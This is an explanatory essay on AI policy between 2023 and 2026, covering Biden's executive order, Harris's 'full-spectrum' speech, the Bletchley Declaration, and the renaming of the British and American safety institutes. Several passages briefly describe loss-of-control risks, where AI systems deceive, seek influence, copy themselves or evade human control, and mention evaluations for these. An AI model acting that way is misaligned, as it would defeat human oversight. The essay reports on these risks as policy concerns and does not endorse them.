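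Her point about regulation is harder to answer, partly because Biden had publicly described the Act as a way to keep unproven systems off the market, a use that the Commerce Department's reasoning would not have justified. She and the department disagreed less on the narrower question of reports. She thought a president could lawfully order AI companies to disclose security weaknesses if he tied the demand to specific foreign threats and concrete defence needs. Trump revoked the order within weeks of her article, leaving the legal argument unsettled.

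### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Biden used a different statute to reach foreign developers. On the day he signed the order, he notified Congress, in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 118-75* (2023), that he was also acting under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, as part of a national emergency declared in 2015 over malicious hacking. He told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their computers to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rules would also require foreign resellers of American computing power to check their customers' identities.

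The order made no exemption for allies. Under such a rule, a British company that rented American servers for a big enough training run would have been reported to the US government, and the British government would not have been entitled to anything in return. Raul and Mushka warned that allied governments might be frustrated if the United States collected information on their leading companies without consulting them. This part of the order comes closest to serving the United States to an ally's disadvantage, though the effect on Britain was mostly theoretical because the temporary threshold was again 10²⁶ operations and virtually no model had reached it.

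The order also sought to attract AI experts from around the world. Biden wanted them to come to America "not just to study, but to stay", and he told officials to speed up their visas and modernise their immigration routes. Britain was trying to recruit from the same small group of specialists for its own testing team.

### Civil rights, workers and privacy

Most of the document has nothing to do with frontier AI. In its opening paragraph Biden listed fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers and weaker competition beside risks to national security, and he gave agencies work to do on nearly all of them. These are some of the instructions:

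| Area | Who had to act | What they had to produce | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Labor Department | Guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when AI helps to choose staff | 365 days |
| Criminal justice | Attorney General | A report on AI in sentencing, bail, parole, police surveillance and crime forecasting | 365 days |
| Housing | Housing Department | Guidance on tenant screening and on the targeting of housing advertisements | 180 days |
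| Public benefits | Health Department | A plan for automated decisions, covering notice to claimants and appeals to a human | 180 days |
| Work | Labor Department | Principles for employers on job losses, working conditions and data about employees | 180 days |
| Jobs | Council of Economic Advisers | A report on AI's effects on the labour market | 180 days |
| Health care | Health Department | A safety programme to record clinical errors caused by AI | 365 days |
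| Privacy | Office of Management and Budget | A review of the personal data that agencies buy, including from data brokers | No date set |

The order required the Labor Department to make clear that employers who use AI to monitor staff must still pay them for every hour they work. Biden also encouraged the board that sets accessibility standards to consult the public and give advice on systems that track people's eyes, gait or hand movements, because such systems may treat disabled people unfairly.

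Nearly all of this directed agencies to produce reports, plans, guidance and principles. Biden could not order independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission to do anything, so he "encouraged" them to use their powers. Developers of large models, however, had to report to the government on dangers involving weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most of the order's pages cover matters outside the scope Britain had set for its summit, but the duties the order put on frontier developers concerned much the same dangers that Britain had chosen.

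The order's civil-rights instructions could still have an effect. American law already forbade landlords and employers to discriminate, and guidance on how the law applies to software can change what a cautious company does. Biden had less existing law to work with on privacy. He admitted that he needed Congress, and asked it to limit the personal data that companies collect and to ban advertising aimed at children.

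### American leadership abroad

Section 11, "Strengthening American Leadership Abroad", is more one-sided than diplomatic language usually is. Biden told the Secretary of State to expand talks with allies to advance their "understanding of existing and planned AI-related guidance and policies of the United States". The Secretary was also to lead efforts to establish a "strong international framework" for AI, and to encourage other countries to back voluntary commitments like those American companies had made. The Commerce Department was to lead work on global technical standards, following the principles of NIST's existing risk-management guide. Officials were to incorporate the same guide into a handbook on AI for developing countries.

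In each case American officials would lead, and the starting point would be an American text. Biden told them to work with allies and even with "our competitors", but the section does not name any other country's proposals that the United States might adopt, or mention the summit due to open two days later. The summit's absence probably means little, since an executive order is an instruction to officials and would rarely refer to a foreign conference. The White House fact sheet issued with the order did mention the summit, among other examples of American work with allies.

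Biden was blunter in his speech at the signing, where he said that no government "anywhere in the world" had ever done anything more significant to make AI safe and trustworthy. He said Harris was going to Britain to show how America was "setting the standard". He mentioned her trip twice but never the summit, though he praised the G7's new code of conduct for AI developers and spoke of working with the United Nations. He also said that foreign leaders kept asking him whether the United States would lead.

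Harris spoke first and did mention the event, calling it the "Global Summit on AI Safety". She said the administration intended its domestic actions to be a model for international action, and that America could build a global consensus on AI "in a way that no other country can".

Most such claims are routine and are weak evidence of rivalry. Harris's last one is stronger evidence because it concerned the role of broker, which was Britain's best case for leading. She claimed that role for the United States alone, on the eve of her flight to London. She may well have been thinking of her audience in the room and not of Sunak, but a British official reading the transcript had reason to be annoyed. Judging whether the White House also chose the date to upstage him would require knowing when it planned the signing and whom it told.

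### Britain's choice not to legislate

Biden said in the East Room that AI "must be governed" and that there was no way around it. Four days earlier, Sunak had argued against rushing to regulate because he thought governments did not yet understand the models well enough. His ministers planned no AI bill.

The two positions were closer than they look. Section 4.2 imposed a duty to provide information, which Sunak said governments lacked, and it did not forbid anything. A British minister could have defended a similar duty as a way of learning enough to regulate later. The United States did not legislate either. Biden said at the signing that Congress still had to act, and Mehra counted more than 120 AI bills in Congress by January 2025, of which only a handful had become law, mostly as parts of larger packages that promoted research.

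Biden could go further than Sunak partly because he could use an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety test results to the government. Sunak would probably have needed a new Act of Parliament to impose a similar duty.

His choice left Britain with only a set of promises when the summit opened, while the United States had a compulsory scheme on paper. Raul and Mushka argue that the Bletchley agreement depended on companies' voluntary openness, while the order showed that Washington was ready to use "hard" power. They say the Americans built on the order's momentum, "did not take a back seat at the summit" and influenced the direction of the talks. They were enthusiastic about American leadership, and their evidence of influence at the summit is mostly a speech that Harris gave outside it. Still, it is fair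 to say that the United States gave the most forceful response that week to Sunak's call for other governments to take extreme risks seriously.

Although the British institute had no statutory basis, it was still testing American models in 2025, after Biden's order had been revoked. Its arrangement with the companies depended on their goodwill rather than on the outcome of US elections.

### What agencies carried out before the rescission

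Agencies acted quickly on the order. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had finished every task due within 90 days. Nine agencies had sent the Department of Homeland Security assessments of how AI might endanger critical infrastructure such as power and transport. On the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed more than a hundred actions, all on schedule.

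These were the administration's own counts, and many of the tasks only required an agency to publish something by a deadline. Some results were still useful. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) mentions the Labor Department's hiring guidance for contractors, a health programme to record clinical errors caused by AI, and a strategy for regulating AI in drug development.

The reporting duty was less complete than the count suggests. Raul and Mushka had thought that section 4.2 took effect by itself and that the Commerce Department needed to add little more than filing instructions. The department evidently disagreed, because in September 2024 it proposed a formal rule. Each quarter, companies would have to report any covered training run or cluster planned for the next six months, and answer the department's questions within 30 days. A company that stopped such work would have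 to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report. The proposal also raised the minimum connection speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required the machines to be in one data centre, so the rule would have covered clusters spread over several sites.

The rule would have applied to companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches. That includes Google, but it is less clear whether the rule would have covered its London laboratory if the laboratory counts as a separate British company. The public had until 11 October to comment. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November. The order's most important duty therefore still rested on one survey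 and a draft rule. Trump, who had promised to repeal the order, had by then won the election and would take office in two months.

### What survived

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios in October 2024 that it would make no sense for the next president to throw the agencies' work away. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, along with 77 other orders and memoranda, in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). The stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and did not mention AI. Three days later he signed another order, reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for an action plan within 180 days. In March he notified Congress of the revocation, in the White House's *House Document 119-28*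 (2025), because Biden had used emergency economic powers.

Revoking the order did not undo everything officials had done under it. Trump told two of his senior advisers to review the actions taken under all 78 documents and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate", so each agency's guidance stood until someone changed it. The government also kept whatever information companies had given it in the 2024 survey. But the instruction to the Commerce Department to require reports ended at once, which removed the main reason for the proposed rule.

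The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try to use it again to get reports from AI developers. The American institute also continued after the order was revoked. In June 2026, Trump signed an order under which companies may voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

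## Harris's London speech and the dispute over what "AI safety" means

In a speech at the US embassy in London on 1 November, Harris argued that "AI safety" has to cover harms that people already suffer, such as bias, fraud and disinformation, as well as rare, extreme dangers such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. This is the full-spectrum framing. Biden's executive order, signed two days earlier, also covered both kinds of harm, including biological weapons and biased hiring software. As Harris spoke, delegates were meeting at Bletchley Park for a summit that Sunak had built around the gravest dangers. His approach is the catastrophic-risk framing, on which AI safety is chiefly about the rare, extreme dangers. Harris and Sunak were closer in their views than these labels suggest.

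### Sunak's account of the dangers

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build. He said terrorists could use it to spread fear, and criminals could use it for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse. In "the most unlikely but extreme cases", he said, people could lose control of AI completely. He then quoted experts' May declaration on the "risk of extinction from AI".

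After raising the risk of extinction, Sunak immediately played it down. He said people did not need to be "losing sleep" over it and that some experts thought it would never happen. He still wanted to act, because the consequences would be so serious if it did happen and because many of the biggest developers were giving the warning themselves. By this reasoning, the danger could be improbable and still be serious enough to justify spending money to learn more about it.

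The discussion paper that ministers published that week, which was not a statement of policy, gives more space to ordinary harms than the speech did. It groups its examples under societal harms, misuse and loss of control, and puts societal harms first, with sections on false information, lost jobs and bias. Officials described two ways that people could lose control of AI. They could hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they could no longer take them back, or a system could actively work to increase its own influence. Such a system would need a disposition to reduce human control, whether from someone's instructions or from unintended goals acquired in training, and the ability to succeed against people trying to stop it. Officials pointed to early signs of relevant abilities, such as lying consistently in simple games, but called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and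 hotly disputed risk".

Sunak was less tentative in the negotiations before the summit. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported on 19 October that he was pressing other countries to sign a joint text describing AI as capable of "catastrophic harm".

### Harris at the embassy

About 250 people heard Harris's speech, which lasted 15 minutes. Harris began with the dangers that Sunak had emphasised. She spoke of cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and of AI-designed biological weapons that could endanger millions of lives, and said that these threats were "profound" and demanded global action. Then she gave four examples of harms that were already happening:

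- An elderly man loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm.
- An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs.
- A young father goes to prison wrongly because of biased facial recognition.
- People around the world cannot tell fact from fiction because of AI-made disinformation.

Each time, she asked whether the harm was not "existential" for the person, for his family or, in the last case, for democracy. On her definition, making AI safe therefore required governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable.

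Her announcements mostly concerned the everyday end of that spectrum. The White House's list, reproduced in The American Presidency Project's *FACT SHEET* (2023), starts with the American institute. Draft rules would require federal agencies to assess the effects of their AI systems, consult the public and offer people a way to appeal. Ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on issues such as democracy, workers' rights and transparency. The White House would also hold a competition to build tools that block fraudulent phone calls made with cloned voices. Harris also announced that 30 countries, including Britain, had joined an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, so the two governments had cooperated on at least one item in her speech.

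About half an hour before Harris spoke, her office sent reporters a background briefing from an unnamed White House official. Bilbassy-Charters (2023) passed it on to the rest of the press in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023*. The official said that "many voices" wanted governments to have an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats, and that Harris was "using her time in the United Kingdom to make the case" for attention to other harms as well. The official also said she would "re-assert US global leadership on AI" and was rallying other countries to "subscribe to the same vision".

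The official's remarks are good evidence of competition over the definition of AI safety. The official made them before the speech and openly described an attempt, during a visit to an ally's summit, to change what other governments worried about. However, the official did not name Sunak, and Sunak had not explicitly asked for an overriding focus on catastrophe.

Harris was also milder than the briefing. She said that American policies would "serve as a model for global policy", but she did not claim in the speech that the United States led the world on AI. The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI* nonetheless reported that she stressed a continued American leadership role, which seems to come from the briefing rather than the speech. Stickings's *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'* more carefully attributed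 the line about reasserting leadership to the official. Harris's definition was also softer than in the advance text, because she added "I offer that" to the line about what "we must" address "to define AI safety".

Sunak told Harris at Downing Street that evening that the speech was "incredibly significant", but he was hosting her in front of cameras and probably would have praised it whatever he thought.

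### How far apart they were

The two speeches covered much the same dangers:

| Danger | Sunak, 26 October | Harris, 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | AI could make them easier to build | AI-designed weapons could endanger millions |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals could use AI for them | Attacks could come on an unprecedented scale |
| Disinformation | A tool for criminals and a subject for his new institute | A threat to democracy |
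| Abusive images | Child sexual abuse | Explicit deepfakes of an adult |
| Bias | A subject for his new institute | Wrongful imprisonment and discrimination |
| Loss of human control | Unlikely, but serious enough to act on | No mention |

The last row shows the clearest disagreement, though Harris's frequent use of the word "existential" makes it easy to miss. Sunak connected extinction with "super intelligence". Harris applied the phrase "existential threats" to cyberattacks and biological weapons, both of which need a human attacker. Her full spectrum of risks left out the most extreme one, systems that people can no longer control, although the executive order she was promoting covered models that could evade human control through deception.

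Harris and the UK government barely disagreed about the definition of AI safety itself. In its introduction to the summit, the government defined it as "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms could be physical, psychological or economic, and could affect anyone from a single person to the whole world.

Harris wanted governments to treat everything in her broad definition of AI safety as one subject. British ministers chose to focus the summit on misuse and loss of control, arguing that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle misinformation, bias and mass automation.

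They also had different technology in mind. Three of her four examples involve systems that mostly fell outside the summit's scope. The discussion paper excluded even DALL-E 3, a powerful image generator, as too narrow to count as frontier AI, and facial recognition and a health insurer's algorithm are narrower still. With that scope, the summit could have done little for the elderly man or the young father. Only the flood of disinformation clearly involves the kind of model the summit was meant to discuss.

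The plans for the two national institutes differed less than the speeches did. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that the institute would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four early priorities for testing: capabilities useful to attackers, societal impacts, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The section on societal impacts covers privacy, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy. The institute appointed Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead this work. The American institute was to evaluate "dangerous capabilities" and write guidance for regulators on discrimination, privacy and the labelling of AI content.

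Delegates at Bletchley had a similar argument on the day Harris spoke. One of the first day's four roundtables on risks covered AI's effects on society. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries discussed with the session chairs, records that group's view that frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Harris's looser use of "existential" therefore had supporters inside Sunak's summit. The group on loss of control, which discussed the literal danger and was chaired by a Singaporean minister, concluded that the models of the time did not present an existential risk, though it could not rule one out for later models.

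### The case for concentrating on extreme risks

A dangerous virus can spread across borders. Only governments hold the secret knowledge needed to test whether a model would help someone make one, which Sunak gave as a reason for building a testing team inside the state. By contrast, someone whom police wrongly arrest can turn to the courts in their own country. Harris said that existing laws on privacy, transparency and consumer protection were enforceable and already applied to AI companies. That is a good reason to enforce those laws, but it does little to show that 28 countries needed to meet about them.

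Britain also had a practical argument, based on which countries attended. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, a commentary by Michael Frank for the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that existing talks on AI either focused on other matters or took place among advanced economies. Nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, did not belong to the G7, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) or the Global Partnership on AI. With such a mixed group, it made sense to begin with a subject on which everyone's interests were close, and Frank thought agreement on biological weapons should be fairly easy to reach.

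Critics questioned the focus on the most capable models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, argued before the summit that risk depends on where people use a system, not simply on its abilities. A fairly weak system can do unexpected harm when someone puts it to a new use without testing it for that use. The institute therefore wanted governments to agree on an "expansive definition of safety". Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* quoted experts who still thought, after the Royal Society speech, that Sunak gave too much weight to speculative catastrophes.

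Some critics thought that AI companies had promoted the idea of a frontier so that governments would leave their current products alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute had complained in July that "frontier model" was an undefinable, moving target that let existing models escape regulation. Two months later, ministers renamed their Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. CSIS reported the wider charge that corporate interests had captured AI safety. It also noted that most of the civil society groups in London that week met at the British Library because they had not been invited to Bletchley.

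The complaint about scope is fair, but it applies equally to the White House's July commitments. British officials also consulted outside groups at four official events before the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* says that participants broadly accepted the frontier risks on the agenda and asked for deepfakes and disinformation to get attention too. This is the organisers' own account, but it suggests that many participants wanted a longer agenda and did not object to what was already on it.

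The British position was most vulnerable in its promise that others would deal with bias and misinformation. Ministers pointed to work at the OECD, the Council of Europe and elsewhere, and to a domestic white paper on regulation, which set out plans but was not law. If the other bodies did little, a summit "complementary" to their efforts would have left no one dealing with these everyday harms.

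### The case for the full spectrum

Harris's case rests first on evidence of harms AI already causes, such as an algorithm wrongly ending someone's benefits or a false match putting a man in prison. Officials who deal with such cases can learn from their mistakes. She also made a political point, though only in passing. CSIS thought policymakers were underestimating how sceptical of AI many people had become, including artists, trade unionists and civil rights groups. A government that talks only about engineered pandemics may not win them over.

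Britain's discussion paper offers a better argument for her framing. Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and researchers usually discuss it in connection with loss of control. But a biased model also behaves in ways its developers did not intend, and officials wrote that such discrimination "can be seen as a kind of alignment problem". Their chapter on loss of control also listed medical algorithms that misdiagnosed American patients, as an example of organisations trusting a flawed system because it is cheap or usually good enough. On this view, a government that cannot catch a faulty insurance algorithm is unlikely to catch a much cleverer system, and dealing with both ends of the spectrum of risks takes some of the same skills.

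Harris instead relied on two senses of the word "existential". A catastrophe is existential when it threatens humanity's survival, whereas losing a healthcare plan "feels" existential to the man who loses it. Both harms can deserve government action, but it doesn't follow that one institute or one summit should take on both.

The Spectator's *Kamala Harris doesn’t get AI* (2023) was much ruder. It described the speech as "14 minutes of waffle" and argued that sometimes the issue really is that the technology might kill everyone. It also objected that people were already losing their healthcare plans, spreading lies and going to prison wrongly without any help from AI. But there is reason to regulate an insurer's algorithm even if human clerks are no better. A clerk's mistake affects the files on one desk, while an insurer can apply a faulty algorithm to every customer, and the customers may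 not be able to find out why it decided as it did.

The charge of vagueness is partly right, since the speech was general but the list of initiatives issued with it was specific. The more serious problem is that Harris offered no way to set priorities. Few people would disagree that "we must manage all these dangers," but the statement is of little use to an official with a small team. Britain's AI Safety Institute reported in 2024 that it had taken on 23 technical researchers, and a group of that size has to decide what to test first. Sunak had at least said what he thought should take priority.

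### What the Bletchley Declaration committed countries to

The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, included both framings but treated them differently. The signatories noted that AI was already used in housing, employment, education, health and justice, and that it posed "significant risks" there. They called fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and several related matters "critically important", and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". On frontier AI, they warned of catastrophic harm, named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns, and described the need to understand these risks as "especially urgent".

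The text's promises are less balanced than its descriptions, because it recognises Harris's concerns but most of the work it plans addresses Sunak's. Countries welcomed the efforts of other international bodies on bias, privacy and Harris's other concerns. For frontier AI, they set themselves an agenda that included a shared scientific understanding of the risks, national policies based on it, tools for safety testing and an international research network.

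The signatories also used the word "safety" in a way that fits his framing better than hers. They listed safety alongside fairness, bias mitigation and privacy in the paragraph on everyday harms, and wrote in the next paragraph that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier. On Harris's definition, fairness is part of safety, so nobody who held that view strictly would have listed them side by side, but the United States still endorsed the wording.

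Sunak did not get everything. The words "extinction", "existential" and "superintelligence" do not occur in the Declaration, and loss of control survives only as "issues of control". Negotiators had toned down this part. Milligan and Deutsch quoted passages from a draft dated 16 October, which can be set against the final text:

| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Possible harm | "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
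| Where the harm comes from | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Control | "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Place of misuse and control | "The most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks" |
| Models whose developers have a special responsibility | "potentially dangerous" | "potentially harmful" |
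| Duty to make AI safe | "must be" | "should be" |

The reporters quoted four passages containing the word "dangerous", and negotiators removed it from all four but kept "catastrophic", the word Sunak had pushed for. The most substantial edit concerned control. The draft described a system acting on its own to gain power over people, an idea the discussion paper had called hotly disputed. Even a reader who thinks that idea absurd can accept the final wording, because any machine that does something its makers did not want has an issue of control.

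Milligan and Deutsch named cybersecurity and biotechnology as the draft's particular concerns, and the final text adds that frontier AI "may amplify risks such as disinformation". The addition looks like a step towards Harris's position, though the reporters may have left disinformation out of their summary of the draft.

There is little evidence that the Americans prompted these changes. Officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, a week before Harris spoke, so her speech probably came too late to affect it, though American negotiators could have made the same points in private. The only outside requests that Milligan and Deutsch described came from the European Commission, which wanted the text to reflect its own legislation, including a focus on cyberattacks and on advanced systems escaping control. The Commission therefore probably did not request the edit that removed power-seeking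 AI.

After the summit Britain moved a little further towards the full-spectrum view. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised" and includes a section on tackling current harms with the same energy and urgency as those at the frontier. It attributes this point to Sunak's speech at the Royal Society. In that speech Sunak said that his institute would examine bias and misinformation, but he did not say that governments should treat them as urgently as the extreme risks. His officials may have read the speech generously, or they may have been responding to the direction of the discussion.

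### What the renamings of 2025 did to each definition

Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. On 14 February Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had succeeded Sunak's, told the Munich Security Conference that Britain's institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of AI. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

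In the same announcement, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with the institute's November 2023 remit, which listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the first things to test. Perhaps the institute had done little on bias since then, in which case Kyle was dropping a plan rather than an existing programme. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, saw the announcement as a significant change. So did Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*. She noted that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" in its public materials with "societal resilience", a phrase she found obscure.

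In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that he thought the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that his department was already addressing bias through other schemes, such as a Fairness Innovation Challenge. Ministers had defended the summit's narrow scope with much the same argument in 2023, and it met the same doubt. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for harms such as bias. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) warned that the institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory pointed towards military uses of insecure models.

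The promise about freedom of speech is odd, because free speech was not among the institute's testing priorities in 2023. Kyle may have been addressing an American audience. Trump had taken office less than four weeks earlier. Rachovitsa sees the renaming, and both countries' refusal to sign a statement at that month's AI summit in Paris, as part of a British move towards his administration's priorities. The timing fits that interpretation, though Kyle's letter does not mention the United States.

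The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) defines safety as preventing harm in general, as in aviation, while security often implies an adversary, as when airport staff search bags. Most of Kyle's list fits the second meaning. Fraud and child abuse images are neither rare nor catastrophic, but they stayed in the remit because criminals cause them deliberately. Of Harris's four examples, the new remit comes closest to covering the case of the woman threatened with deepfakes. It does not obviously cover the elderly man or the young father, whom badly made systems harmed without anyone intending it.

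Kyle kept loss of control in the British institute's remit, although it does not fit the new name because it needs no human adversary. He wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government could not afford to ignore this. The remit had therefore shrunk to roughly the Bletchley summit's scope of misuse and loss of control, with the addition of ordinary crime. By 2026 the institute was part of the Cabinet Office, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute* described its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", without specifying which risks.

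The American change was more openly political. On 3 June 2025, the Trump administration announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted by CIO Dive) and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Carvao (2025), in the opinion article *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

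Testing for dangerous abilities survived, however. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted the centre to study "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and foreign influence through AI systems made by America's adversaries. Rachovitsa objects that "demonstrable" is a strange word for a list that excludes harms with many documented victims. She also reports that NIST, the centre's parent agency, told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Lutnick's list included cyberattacks and biological weapons, the two threats Harris had acknowledged before making her own case, but not discrimination or loss of control.

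## How a planned British testing hub became two national institutes

In the autumn of 2023, some British officials hoped that Britain would run the world's main centre for testing frontier AI. They wanted other countries to strengthen Sunak's AI taskforce so that it could test new models from anywhere before their public release. The United States founded its own institute instead, and by the first day of the summit British officials were preparing to urge other governments to do the same.

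It is hard to judge how firm the hub plan was, because the only evidence is a few remarks and press reports. Oliver Dowden said in New York in September that the taskforce could become "a permanent institutional structure, with an international offer". Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*, which drew on a Guardian story, reported that Sunak's advisers had travelled to China, the EU and the United States to negotiate the summit's statement, and that the government was promoting the taskforce for a global role. A draft agenda referred to an "AI Safety Institute" through which countries could cooperate on examining frontier models for threats to national security. But London Loves Tech's *Downing Street ponders creating 'AI Safety Institute'* (2023) added that Sunak's representative had sounded doubtful about such a body the week before, so some people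 in the government evidently wanted a hub more than others did.

### What a hub would have required

A hub would have needed models from many more companies, including Meta and Microsoft, on terms clear enough for foreign governments to rely on. Only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had promised Britain early or priority access, and at the end of September officials were still negotiating over what that access meant.

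The hub would also have needed secret information about threats. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, told MPs a week after the event that companies cannot test properly for the worst cyber and biological dangers because they do not know enough about the most extreme threats (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). That is a good reason for governments to do the testing, but it is also a reason not to have one government test for all the others. British testers would have known what British intelligence knew, plus whatever their allies chose to share. The Americans would have had to hand over sensitive knowledge about weapons or accept tests designed without it.

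If British testers had found that an unreleased American model could plan an attack on a power grid, they could have warned the company and the White House, but they could not have stopped the company from releasing the model in the United States. A foreign government would also have known about a dangerous weakness in an American product before American officials, who would have depended on London for the details.

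American officials could dislike this arrangement even if they trusted Britain. They do not seem to have discussed the hub in public, so their reasons have to be inferred, but the executive order makes one fairly clear. Biden had just required developers to report their test results to the Commerce Department. The department therefore needed people who could judge whether the tests were any good, and it would have been odd to rely on another country for all of that expertise.

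### The British taskforce

When ministers announced the taskforce in April 2023, in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, they said its main purpose was to build "sovereign" British capability in foundation models, the broadly trained models behind products such as ChatGPT, and to spread their use through the economy. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first trials within six months. The announcement also covered safety, which Michelle Donelan called the greatest capability the country could develop, because people and businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it.

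This makes Sunak's June boast about outspending other governments on AI safety less impressive, because he was counting the same £100 million that ministers had announced seven weeks earlier, largely for infrastructure and procurement. *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation that partnered with the taskforce, said the body's purpose had "always been the same", to evaluate, discuss and mitigate risks, but the April announcement doesn't support that.

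Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce in June and turned it into a testing team. He reported to both Sunak and Donelan, which gave him unusual influence for the head of a small unit. In the taskforce's first progress report, published in September (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), he wrote that the whole department of roughly 1,500 civil servants had employed one frontier AI researcher when he arrived. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his PhD to join the government.

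Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience at the frontier. The total rose from three years in June to 50 in early September, and to 150 by 30 October, according to the second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). This is a strange measure because one professor with fifteen years' experience counts as much as five researchers with three years each, so it doesn't show the size of the team. Still, the growth was real, and fast for a government department that, as Hogarth admitted, could not match what companies paid.

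The taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most respected researchers in the field, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung joined the taskforce from OpenAI, where she had led governance work. The taskforce also had 11 partner organisations, several of them American. One of the partners, ARC Evals, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release to see whether they could copy themselves and keep running without human help.

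By the time of the summit, Britain had what Hogarth called the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. The team could plausibly have formed the core of an international hub if other governments had wanted one.

### From the "world's first" institute to a second one

Sunak announced on 26 October that Britain would set up the "world's first AI safety institute". It would be a national body, but Chatham House noted the same day that it would monitor risks and share its findings worldwide. In a PoliticsHome article just before the summit, Clifford still described something larger, a new international effort led by Britain, and hoped the meeting would speed up the growth of "international public sector capacity". Either a hub or a group of cooperating institutes would have fitted that description.

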